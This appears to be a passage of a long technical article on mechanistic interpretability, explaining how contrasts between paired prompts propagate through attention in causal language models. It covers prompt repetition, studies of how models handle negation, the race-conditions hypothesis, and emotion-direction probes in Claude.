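| give | 10 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| cover | 4 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| play | 24 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| drive | 3 | 24 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| stay | 6 | 17 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The results for "drive" and "stay" fit the idea that the clue to a word's sense often comes after the word, but the samples are tiny. With three same-sense pairs and 24 different-sense pairs, the score for "drive" comes from 72 comparisons, and each same-sense pair appears in a third of them. Each score is also the best over all layers, which makes a high score more likely by chance. Jin calls these two cases exploratory and says that stronger claims would need more models, more data and simpler measures for comparison. The scores for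 "break", "give" and "cover" drop at the final token, so the end of a sentence is not always the best place to look for a word's sense.

Sentence structure can also depend on later text. "After the politician signed the bill" might continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. Linguists call a sentence that leads readers towards the wrong structure a garden-path sentence. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) uses a low predicted probability for the disambiguating word as evidence that the model had already favoured the other structure.

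*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examined the ambiguous stage directly with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, features for both structures were active before the sentence resolved the ambiguity. Turning up subject features and turning off object features at the final noun, while also adjusting features that mark the end of a clause, reversed the model's preferred continuation. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The model therefore used the structural information to predict the next word, although the identified features reproduced its behaviour only roughly.

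A causal model cannot revise the state at "bill" after processing "was", so any correction has to take place at "was" or later. Hanna and Mueller looked for such a correction in the larger Gemma-2-2b by asking it questions about completed sentences. For example, they asked whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where the correct answer is no. Gemma answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 70.9% for another. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its earlier predictions, and changing the earlier features made little difference to its accuracy. Hanna and Mueller also found no sign that it built new features for the correct structure, and many of the influential features only promoted "Yes" or "No".

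People slow down sharply at the disambiguating word. Models show a weaker effect, possibly because they track several possible sentence structures at once. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this with recurrent neural network grammars, which are not transformers and build a sentence's structure as they process it. The predicted slowdown remained orders of magnitude smaller than the human one even when the correct structure was removed from the model's options. The paper suggests that people also do extra processing, such as reanalysing the sentence.

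### Feeding the text twice

When a text appears twice in the input, each token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, used this to improve text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as search. Their example compares "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The first three words have identical states in both, so averaging over all positions makes the sentences look too similar. Their method, echo embeddings, prompts the model to rewrite or repeat the text and averages only over the second copy.

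To check that the second copy contained information from later in the sentence, Springer and colleagues compared sentences with identical first halves in Mistral-7B. One ending paraphrased the original sentence's ending, and the other had a different meaning. They averaged the states over only the first half of the second copy. The original's average was typically closer to the paraphrase's, and only the endings in the first copy could have caused that difference. Without further training, repetition raised Mistral-7B's average score on a subset of MTEB, a standard set of embedding tests, from 45.88 to 55.07. After training for the task, it raised the score on the full English set only from 63.98 to 64.68. Processing a text twice also doubles the compute.

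Later comparisons of whole-text embeddings are mixed. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared echo embeddings with a prompt that asks the model to condense the text into one word. On a selection of MTEB tests, echo embeddings scored higher than the prompt with LLaMA-2-7B (47.28 against 44.57) but lower with Mistral-7B (43.23 against 46.25). The paper's own method runs the text through the model once in its original order and once with the words reversed, then averages the two vectors, so that each word has its left context in one run and its right context in the other. Adding this method to echo embeddings raised LLaMA-2-7B's average on seven sentence-similarity tests from 75.17 to 79.05.

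The evidence is more consistent for individual tokens. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) trained seven models to label tokens, for example as parts of names. In every model, repetition scored higher on average than the better of two ways of removing the causal mask, by 0.09 to 3.09 points. This may be because the models were originally trained with the mask. *Causal2Vec* (2025) warns of this mismatch and keeps the mask, adding a token that a small bidirectional encoder computes from the whole text.

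Repeating the prompt can also improve a model's answers. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested seven commercial models in February and March 2025 for *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), giving them the whole prompt twice and telling them not to reason step by step. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question after the list, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition had five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because such reasoning often begins by restating the question.

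*PARTREP* (2026) reduces the computation by repeating only the tokens that a selector ranks as most useful. Attention computation grows with the square of the length, so repeating a quarter of the prompt takes about 1.6 times as much attention computation as a single copy, compared with four times for repeating the full prompt. Selecting the tokens takes some additional computation.

If the Tylenol prompt appeared twice in a row, the second digit could attend to "000mg of Tylenol" in the first copy, and the model could represent the danger there. The states at the first digit would be the same as in the single prompt. Comparing a danger probe's outputs at the two digits could therefore help distinguish a guess from a representation based on the full dose. However, "I just took" in the second copy would no longer work as a negative control, because it comes after the first digit and its states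 can differ between the two runs.

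## How attention carries the contrast to later positions

The token "000" is the same in both Tylenol prompts ("1000mg" and "8000mg"), so the contrast at that position is zero at layer 0. Only attention moves information between positions, so the first contrast at "000", or at any other position in the shared suffix, must come through attention.

### One head in the first layer

At a position t after the digit, the token is the same in both runs, so an attention head in the first layer computes the same query there. The head's keys and value vectors are also the same at every position except d. In run A, the head at t gives the digit attention weight a, and the digit's value vector is v. In run B, these are a′ and v′.

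The weights on the other positions sum to 1 − a. The digit doesn't change the scores of those positions, only the denominator that they share, so a larger weight on the digit shrinks all the other weights by the same factor. The weighted mean of the other value vectors, m, is therefore the same in both runs. The head's two outputs are

o = av + (1 − a)m

o′ = a′v′ + (1 − a′)m

and subtracting them gives

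Δo = a′v′ − av − (a′ − a)m

The last term is there because any extra attention to the digit comes at the expense of the other tokens.

Suppose a = 0.1, a′ = 0.2, v = (1, 0), v′ = (0, 1) and m = (0.5, 0.5). Then a′v′ is (0, 0.2), av is (0.1, 0) and (a′ − a)m is (0.05, 0.05), so Δo = a′v′ − av − (a′ − a)m = (−0.15, 0.15). The digit's weight doubles if its score is about 0.81 higher in run B, since this raises the ratio of its weight to the combined weight of the other positions from 1/9 to 1/4.

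Two things have changed in this example: the vector that the digit passes on, and how much of it position t takes. The formula can be split accordingly:

Δo = a′(v′ − v) + (a′ − a)(v − m)

The first part comes from the changed value vector and the second from the changed weight. However, the split isn't unique. It is equally correct to multiply the value change by the old weight a and the weight change by v′ − m, or to use the average of the two runs in both places. The total is always (−0.15, 0.15), but the parts differ:

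| Quantities held fixed | Part from changed values | Part from changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| a′ and v | (−0.20, 0.20) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| a and v′ | (−0.10, 0.10) | (−0.05, 0.05) |
| Averages of both runs | (−0.15, 0.15) | (0, 0) |

The changed weight opposes the changed values in the first row, reinforces them in the second and contributes nothing in the third. Claiming that a contrast travels "through the weights" is therefore justified only when the changed weight's contribution is large under every version of the split.

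If the weights are equal, Δo reduces to a(v′ − v). In the earlier four-token example, "000" gave a weight of 1/4 to a digit whose value was 6 or 15, so its contrast after layer 1 was 2.25. If the value vectors are equal but the weights differ, Δo is (a′ − a)(v − m), so a head can pass on a contrast even when the differing token supplies the same value vector in both runs.

The contrast can also vanish. The formula equals a′(v′ − m) − a(v − m), which is zero if, for example, run B gives half the weight to a vector twice as far from m in the same direction. Contrasts from different heads can also cancel, because the model adds the heads' outputs. Whatever remains enters the hidden state at t, where the feed-forward network can transform it.

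### Direct and relayed routes

From the second layer on, m differs between the two runs because other suffix positions now have contrasts too. The query at t may also differ. The digit can therefore influence a later position directly, when that position attends to the digit, or by relay, when it attends to a position in between that has already received information from the digit.

Adding a fifth token, "mg", to the four-token example shows both. Every position again attends equally to itself and to all earlier positions. The digit's contrast is 9 at layer 0, and after two layers the contrast at "mg" is 5.01, from three routes:

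| Route from the digit to "mg" | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in layer 1 | 9 × 1/5 × 6/5 | 2.16 |
| Directly, in layer 2 | 9 × 4/3 × 1/5 | 2.40 |
| To "000" in layer 1, then to "mg" in layer 2 | 9 × 1/4 × 1/5 | 0.45 |

The factors 6/5 and 4/3 appear because a position keeps its old value and also attends to itself. The relay supplies only 9% of the total here, but a trained model can concentrate its attention on a relay instead of the digit.

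In general, a route over L layers to a position k tokens further on is a way of dividing k steps among L layers, where a layer may take no steps. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient

C(L − 1 + k, L − 1)

With two layers and two steps, the formula gives C(3, 1) = 3 routes, as in the table. With 32 layers and ten steps, it gives about 1.1 billion, most of which probably carry almost none of the contrast. Only 32 are direct, one for each layer where the jump could happen. The formula treats all the heads in a layer as one, so counting them separately would give even more routes.

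In the example, the contributions add up exactly because the attention weights are fixed and there are no feed-forward networks. In a real model, the contributions interact. Information that arrives by one route can change a query, and so change how much information a later layer receives by another route. The measured effects of separate routes therefore need not sum to 100%.

Patching one position at a time can also miss important routes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used activation patching on the attention outputs of each layer. Patching layer 18 at a single position had no visible effect, but patching it at all positions had the fourth-largest effect among the attention layers, excluding the first. The paper attributes this to small contributions at several positions that only matter together.

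*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Adding a sequence of learned vectors before the prompt changed how three models judged syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. Restoring the original states at every prompt position, at the latest layer tested before the final one, undid 74–82% of the change. Restoring only the statements of the syllogism did almost nothing. Restoring only the position that produces the answer had a moderate effect in one model (0.43, where 1 is full restoration) and almost none in the other two. Part of this gap is expected, because restoring every position replaces far more of the network. But if the contrast had already settled at the answer position, restoring that position would have removed it.

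### Combining the digit, the unit and the drug

In the Tylenol pair, the model can combine the zeros at "000" with the earlier digit to represent 1,000 or 8,000. At "mg" it can add the unit. "Tylenol" is the first position from which the digit, the zeros, the unit and the drug are all visible, so it is the first where the model could detect an overdose.

Attention alone only adds up weighted vectors. To represent danger, the model needs a step that responds to the combination, and a feed-forward network can provide one. Suppose that attention has given the state at "Tylenol" one entry that is 1 for a number in the high thousands and 0 otherwise, and another that is 1 for milligrams. The token itself supplies a third entry, which is 1 for paracetamol. A unit in the feed-forward network could add the three, subtract 2 and set negative results to zero:

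danger = max(0, number + unit + drug − 2)

The result is 1 for 8000mg of Tylenol and 0 for 1000mg. It is also 0 for "8000 steps", where the unit and the drug are missing. The digit changes one input to this sum, and the other two inputs determine whether that change affects the result. A difference between two numerals can therefore become a difference in danger.

The model can combine the number and the drug at the colon after "Assistant" by attending to each separately, or it can combine them at "Tylenol" or a later word and then pass the resulting representation of danger to the colon. Both routes give the same reply, but in the second, blocking attention from the colon to the digit would have little effect, provided that the intermediate position had already received the information about the digit.

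### How "not" reaches the end of a question

Negation is a well-studied case of this choice between routes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" A good answer to the second is another city, such as Paris. The study built 105,048 pairs from six existing collections covering factual questions, logical reasoning and questions about images, and used four forms of negation: "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means".

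Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of the cases where they had answered the original question correctly.

These pairs differ by an insertion, so the tokens after "not" stand one place further to the right. Yoon and colleagues aligned the matching tokens and skipped the inserted expression. In the algebra for a single head, an insertion corresponds to a = 0, since run A has no such token to attend to. If the shift in position makes no difference, the first contrast at a later token is then

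Δo = a′(v′ − m)

To trace the routes, Yoon and colleagues sorted the prompt into groups. The answer tokens, such as "Spain", help determine the original answer. The answer category tokens, such as "the capital of", specify what kind of answer the question needs. The negation tokens and the last prompt token form groups of their own, and the rest are "other" tokens. For a group G and a receiving position t, the part of the attention output that comes from G is

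Σ_{j in G} α(t,j) v(j)

mapped back to full width and summed over the heads. They replaced this part with its counterpart from the paired prompt, left the rest of the attention output alone, and measured how far the model's preference moved. They did this in both directions, over windows of four layers.

The measure is the log-probability of the alternative answer minus that of the original answer. Suppose the original answer is "Madrid", the alternative is "Paris", and the measure is −6 on the original prompt and 4 on the negated prompt. An intervention on the negated prompt that lowers the measure from 4 to 2.5 has undone 1.5 of the 10-point difference between the prompts, or 15%.

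The main results come from Gemma 3-12B, a Google model with 48 layers, on all 1,540 validation pairs in which it had switched to a suitable alternative. Layer numbers start from zero.

| Path | Layers with the largest effect | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Negation to answer category tokens | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| Answer category tokens to last prompt token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Other tokens to last prompt token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
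| Answer tokens to last prompt token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| Negation directly to last prompt token | – | 1.3% |

The direct path from "not" to the last token has very little effect, although the architecture allows it. The larger effects are consistent with a relay in which information about the negation moves to words such as "the capital of" in early layers, then to the last token more than ten layers later. A relay is possible only if the first step happens in a lower layer than the second.

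Still, each row comes from a separate intervention. Yoon and colleagues caution that the peaks don't identify a unique circuit and that paths can interact in higher layers. The information that leaves "the capital of" in layers 22–25 might not be the information that arrived in layers 8–11. One test would be to restore the early path while holding the later one fixed, which should remove most of the early path's effect if the relay is real. The equally strong path from the other tokens shows that the category words are not the only relay.

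### The later path from "Spain"

The path from the answer tokens peaks last and seems to work differently. "Spain" comes after "not", so its value vector can differ between the prompts. But when Yoon and colleagues intervened separately on the attention weights and the value vectors, they found that the effect came mainly from the weights, with the last prompt token attending less to "Spain".

They do not give separate figures for these two interventions, but measurements of individual heads fit the claim. On factual questions, one head in layer 31 gave the answer tokens 36.3% of its attention without negation and 8.6% with it, in cases where the model avoided the original answer. If v and m stay roughly the same, the head's output changes by −0.277(v − m), which removes much of the support that "Spain" gives to "Madrid". But that head can account for only a small part of the effect. Restoring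 its contribution from the answer tokens moved the preference by 0.8%, compared with 15.6% for the whole path.

The order of the layers suggests how the attention weights change. By layers 22–25, the contrast has reached the last prompt token, where it can alter the queries of later layers. Those queries can then score "Spain" lower in layers 28–31, reducing how much information the last token receives from it.

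When the path measurements replace one group's contribution, they swap av for a′v′ but leave the other tokens' weights unchanged. In the two-number example, the swap would capture (−0.1, 0.2) of the contrast and miss (−0.05, −0.05), which comes from the tokens that lost attention. Part of the effect of attending less to "Spain" may therefore show up under other groups.

### What arrives at the last prompt token

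The contrast that reaches the last prompt token seems more likely to be a general instruction to avoid the usual answer than a signal that already specifies Paris. Yoon and colleagues compared its direction across questions with different answers. In layer 22, the average cosine similarity to the mean direction was 0.853, so most of the contrast is common to all the questions.

Subtracting the mean direction from the last prompt token's state in negated prompts restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3-12B, with the strongest effects around layer 25. Later attention and feed-forward outputs also moved back towards their values in the original prompt. At least in this model, the signal therefore affects the answer as well as being readable. Later components appear to determine the alternative answer, and they tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original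 answer was. When the most strongly promoted candidate is the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

The result is weaker outside the Gemma models. At one fixed layer per model, subtracting the direction raised the rate of original answers as follows:

| Model | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 925 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 1,540 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
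| Llama 3.1-8B | 423 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,304 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

The table does not always use the layer with the largest effect. In Llama, the effect on the log-probability gap peaked at layer 13, but the table uses layer 24. Yoon and colleagues also traced the paths in all four models, but they warn against comparing effect sizes between models. Each model has its own set of successful cases, and Qwen3.5-9B needed a different procedure because some of its layers use linear attention.

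### A relay through the negated word

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a relay in sentences of another form, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers wrote 162 questions in four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of one prompt with the negation and one without, and studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in detail.

By layer 4, a classifier trained on the state at "amphibian", the last token of the negated phrase, could detect with close to perfect accuracy whether "not" had come before it. Since "amphibian" is the same token in both versions, early attention must have brought the information there. This shows that the negation is readable at "amphibian", but not that the model uses it from there.

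They then disabled attention at the last prompt token, a few layers at a time, by letting it attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which many heads attend to by default. In Llama, doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences. The attention outputs in those layers promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Zhou and colleagues used a language model as an annotator to check how common this was. For more than 80% of the sentences, it found such words among the ten most promoted tokens in at least one of the layers examined. It found words related to the original concept among the most suppressed tokens for more than 30%.

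Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model builds a representation of "not gas" and moves it to the end of the sentence, while suppressing "gas" to a lesser extent. The intervention at layer 14 blocks attention to both "not" and "gas", so by itself it doesn't show whether information about "not" reaches the end directly or through the position of "gas". The route through "gas" is more likely, given the content of the attention outputs and how early information about "not" appears at the negated word.

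Their account differs somewhat from that of Yoon and colleagues, in which the last prompt token receives a general signal and later layers compute the alternative. The difference may come partly from the prompts, since "not gas" leaves few options, whereas almost any other city is an acceptable answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" But both studies find that information about "not" reaches other words well before it affects the end of the prompt.

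### When the contrast arrives too late

A relay works only if the information reaches the intermediate position before later positions read from it. The race conditions hypothesis, proposed in 2024, attributes some language model errors to information arriving too late. The name comes from computing, where a race condition is a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first.

The standard example uses the word "bank". John is going fishing and walks to the bank, and the model is asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there. If it answers yes, it has treated the riverbank as a financial institution. Google's Gemini made this mistake in September 2024. It first answered correctly that there was water at the bank, explaining that rivers have banks. When the user then said that John had no cash and asked about an ATM, Gemini answered that most banks have one on their premises.

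In a contrasting text, John is going shopping instead of fishing. The differing token is "fishing" or "shopping", and "bank" is part of the shared suffix. Attention has to carry information from the differing token to "bank" before the model can resolve the word's sense there. It then has to carry that sense from "bank" to the words of the question, and the result from those words to the last prompt token.

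Let r be the first layer whose output at "bank" contains the river sense, and let w be the last layer in which the question tokens take in information from "bank". Attention in layer w uses the hidden states from layer w − 1, so the sense gets through only if

r ≤ w − 1

Suppose the question tokens attend to "bank" in layers 6 to 10, but the state there does not encode the river sense until layer 12. The question tokens then receive a vague or financial sense of the word. A probe could read the river sense at "bank" from layer 12 onward, but no later position receives it.

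The causal mask makes the mistake hard to repair. The question tokens cannot affect the computation at "bank", and the model cannot rerun the lower layers at the question tokens in the same pass. The last prompt token can attend to "bank" in a high layer, or to "fishing" itself, and these routes could correct the answer. The hypothesis requires them to be too weak to do so. The 1.3% effect of the direct path from "not" in Gemma 3-12B shows that a model can make little use of a direct route, although that result concerns a different task.

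The hypothesis predicts that blocking attention from the question to "bank" should affect answers in a limited range of layers and have little effect above that range. It also predicts that copying the corrected state of "bank" from a high layer into a lower one should repair some wrong answers, but only if this happens before the question tokens attend to "bank". Its proponents report both correlational and causal evidence for it and suggest interventions that could prevent such errors while a model is running.

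### Evidence for a deadline

Later experiments on other tasks have found that a change at an early word stops affecting the answer above a certain layer. The clearest evidence comes from *Relation Before Entity* (2026), which studied pairs of prompts that ask for the same relation but name different entities. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" would be such a pair. Across 83 cases, the experiment copied the state from one prompt into the other, at either the entity or the final token.

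| Patched position | Early and middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity token | 90–100% success | 2–4% |
| Final token | about 2.4% | 88–97% |

In the lower layers, the information that determines the answer is still at the entity's position. Above a switch layer, which varies between models, it has moved to the end of the sequence, so changing the entity's state no longer affects the answer. The race conditions hypothesis requires the same for "bank".

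*For What Reason?* (2026) found a similar sequence with the connectives "so" and "yet", which mark whether one statement follows from another or contrasts with it. In a LLaMA model, patching the attention output in early to middle layers affected the answer when done at the connective, and patching it in later middle layers did so at the final token.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning as it judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In one comparison, exchanging the states at the text's positions had no effect from layer 14 onward. The states after the text carried the difference from layer 12 onward. Before layer 12, the difference was spread over many positions, including those of the instruction that precedes the text.

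These experiments support the idea of a deadline, but they don't show that models make mistakes by missing it. To show that, researchers would need to compare the layer at which the river sense appears at "bank" when the model answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. If missing the deadline causes the mistakes, the sense should appear later when the answer is wrong, and moving it to an earlier layer should correct the answer.

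### Other explanations for the same errors

A stronger association may also override the right information even when it arrives in time. Zhou and colleagues found this with negation, where Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer for only 50.5% of the negated sentences. When they disabled attention at all layers above a certain point, accuracy rose to 67.8%, so the model had already processed some of the negations correctly by then and later attention was overriding the result. (The 67.8% is for the best starting layer, so it is somewhat optimistic.) "Bank" and "ATM" often occur together, so a similar shortcut could produce the wrong answer about John even if the river sense had reached the question in time.

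The signal may also be too weak. When Gemma 3-12B wrongly repeated its original answer, the head in layer 31 still reduced its attention to the answer tokens, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. In successful cases, it fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Yoon and colleagues amplified the changes in 606 failed cases by removing what five heads took from the answer tokens and doubling the effect of negation on 256 feed-forward units. The model then repeated its answer in only 57.6% of them. This suggests that negation had reached the right components in many failures but had not changed them enough. It does not rule out late arrival, since a signal that arrives late may also have fewer layers in which to grow.

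Interventions could help separate these explanations. Disabling attention in the late layers should correct errors caused by a shortcut, but it cannot give the question tokens a sense they never received. Moving the corrected state of "bank" to an earlier layer should help most when the problem is timing.

The hypothesis also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model must settle the sense of "bank" before using it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that require finding one entity to get to the next, such as a person's country of birth and then that country's capital. In a substantial share of cases in Llama 3, the final entity became readable in an earlier layer than the intermediate one, and this happened more often in questions with more steps. The order in which probes can read information therefore doesn't reliably show the order in which the model needs it. If the river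 sense appears late at "bank", this might not harm the answer, provided the model can reach it another way.

### Giving later tokens finished states

If timing is the problem, one solution is to let later tokens attend to states that have already been through the whole network. An ordinary transformer can do something similar by generating text. If its reply begins with "John is at a riverbank", the sense it worked out in the upper layers becomes part of the text, and every later token can attend to it from the lowest layer. This could partly explain why reasoning step by step before answering helps a model.

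Looped language models send each token through the same layers several times. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), a new token skips the early passes and joins at the end, where it can attend to earlier tokens whose states are complete. The paper contrasts this with stopping the passes early, which forces every attention head to read "immature prefix states".

After additional training, predictions for new tokens that went through only the last pass matched those of the full four-pass model in 99.8% of cases where the full model was confident. These cases made up 68% of the tokens in a set of mathematics problems. With two passes, agreement rounded to 100% on the confident tokens but was 82.7% on the 6% of tokens where the full model was least certain. One pass is therefore often enough to reproduce the full model's predictions when the earlier states are finished. A test on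 ambiguous words would be needed to show whether finished states also prevent mistakes like the one about the riverbank.

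## Where the contrast appears after the differing token

Attention can carry the contrast to any position after the differing token, but a trained model may represent the change in meaning at only some of them. Sofroniew and colleagues tracked several such changes across token positions and layers in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source of the Tylenol pair.

### Building the emotion directions

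The study starts from 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's direction in a given layer is the average over all its stories minus the average over all emotions.

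Some emotion directions also responded to features of the text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected hidden states from emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions in which those states varied most, taking enough of them to account for half of the variance. They then removed these from the emotion directions.

Projecting a hidden state onto an emotion's direction e(l) gives a reading for that emotion at layer l and position t. Projection is linear, so the difference between the readings for two prompts is

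h_B(l,t) · e(l) − h_A(l,t) · e(l) = Δ(l,t) · e(l)

which is the part of the contrast that points along the emotion's direction. It is zero throughout the shared prefix. It can also be zero at a later position where the contrast is large, if the contrast there points some other way.

### A marriage and an overdose

In one pair, a user who has been married for 10 years says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. In both versions, the user then announces a big anniversary party and asks for advice. At the differing word, the "happy" reading differs most in the early layers, as expected, since the word itself is unfavorable or favorable. In the sentence about the party, where the tokens are the same, the reading differs in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones. The late-layer difference is largest at "throwing", in "We're throwing a big anniversary party", and continues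 at a lower level through the rest of the sentence. It is large again at the colon after "Assistant".

The early layers therefore seem to reflect how cheerful the nearby words are, while the late layers also reflect the state of the marriage. That state matters for the reply because a party means something different for a couple in difficulty.

In the Tylenol pair, by contrast, the early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" reading at the digit, because a 1 and an 8 have much the same emotional content on their own. The difference grows in the late layers as the text continues and peaks sharply at the end of "Assistant:". The user sounds delighted in both versions, so a higher "terrified" reading on the user's words can't reflect the mood the user expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation.

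### Negated feelings

The researchers also compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. At the emotion word, the early layers give similar positive readings for both. By the late layers, the reading remains strongly positive for the first group but has dropped to almost zero for the second. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, even the early layers distinguish the two versions. This may be because "now" has no emotional content to mask the signal that attention brings in. At the colon, the distinction appears only in later layers.

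*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) reports a similar change in GPT-2 small, measuring sentiment along a single direction in the model's activations. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the sentiment measured at "fail" and "doubt" is negative in the first layers and positive a few layers later, while at "like" it changes from positive to negative. Across 27 such examples, the sentiment measured at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases.

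In Claude, the negated reading falls to about zero without becoming negative. The two results are compatible because a scale from bad to good has an opposite end, while someone who is not happy isn't necessarily sad.

### People mentioned again

Another test used 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later statement mentions both people. At each emotion word, the reading for that emotion is high from the early layers on. If a friend is calm and the text later refers to her as "her", the "calm" reading at "her" is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low.

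The word "her" can refer to any woman, so the model has to identify the referent before it can represent her emotion there. The emotion is readable at "her" although it was not readable at every word between the differing token and this one. This looks like retrieval, in which attention brings forward a fact stored at an earlier position when a later word makes it relevant.

### The colon before the reply

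Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the tone of a good reply, to find out whose emotion the readings reflect. In one, a user who has gone more than 24 hours without sleep plans to drive through the night to save on a hotel. The researchers compared the readings at the full stop near the end of the message with those at the colon after "Assistant" and found only a weak correlation (r = 0.11). The "loving" reading was higher at the colon in all eight scenarios, including one in which the user complains about a useless answer.

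They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. The readings at the colon correlated with these averages at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the full stop. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance in common, which is 76% for the colon and 35% for the full stop.

The colon therefore seems to hold an emotional tone that the model has prepared for its reply. Some of its advantage over the full stop is unsurprising, because the full stop comes before both the closing question, "What do you think?", and the label that starts the assistant's turn, and under the causal mask it cannot attend to either. The exact figures may also not generalise, since they come from only eight prompts.

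### What the readings leave open

In the Tylenol pair, the readings do not show whether the model combined the dose and the drug at the colon or combined them at an earlier position and passed the result to the colon. Either could produce the same pattern.

The late-layer contrasts in the shared suffix don't prove a relay either. When a contrast appears at "Tylenol" in a late layer, few layers remain for it to reach the colon, and part of it may be a by-product that no later position uses.

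Sofroniew and colleagues showed that the emotion directions can affect Claude's output. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and ranked them using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to the tokens of an activity, in the middle layers, raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the model uses such directions, but the experiment used different prompts and does not identify the route in the marriage or Tylenol pair.

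The researchers also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion that could be read at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered there. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character expresses an emotion, hides it or talks about something else. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if a lasting record exists, it may be nonlinear, or it may be implicit in the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, from which attention can recall it when needed.

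A low reading can also mean that the information lies in another direction. In dialogues, the directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's were nearly perpendicular. The directions from the stories resemble those for the present speaker, so they could miss much of what the model represents about the other speaker. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the model may represent features of the situation rather than emotions, such as whether the consequences are reversible, and that the emotion directions capture only the part of these features that overlaps with human emotions. On that view, the "terrified" reading for 8000mg could be a partial reading of something like "serious and hard to undo".

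Another objection is that the directions may track vocabulary. The instructions for the stories banned the emotion word and its synonyms, but a story about desperation will still contain many words that often occur near "desperate". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with new stories and replaced the hidden states with averages of static word vectors, which don't change with context. These averages were enough to identify the emotion in stories on new topics. Directions made from the stories were 6 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but those word vectors still recovered a substantial share of the information.

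This weakens the claim that the directions encode emotion concepts in any deep sense. It matters less for the comparisons in the shared suffix, where the words are the same in both prompts. Static vectors would give no difference at "throwing" or at the colon, so context must have produced the contrast at those positions, whatever the directions represent.

### Punctuation as a summary of a clause

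A comma or full stop at the end of a clause can attend to the whole clause and has little meaning of its own to represent, so it is a plausible place for a model to combine the meanings of the preceding words. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues proposed that models collect sentiment at punctuation marks and certain nouns, and that later positions read it from there. They call this the summarization motif.

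Their main test used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, with chance at 50%. They then removed the sentiment direction in every layer by replacing each hidden state's component along it with an average value.

| What the researchers removed | Positions | Accuracy afterwards |
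|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | All tokens | 62% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | 82% |
| The whole state, replaced by the average comma state | Commas only | 81% |
| Random directions | All tokens | Above 99% |

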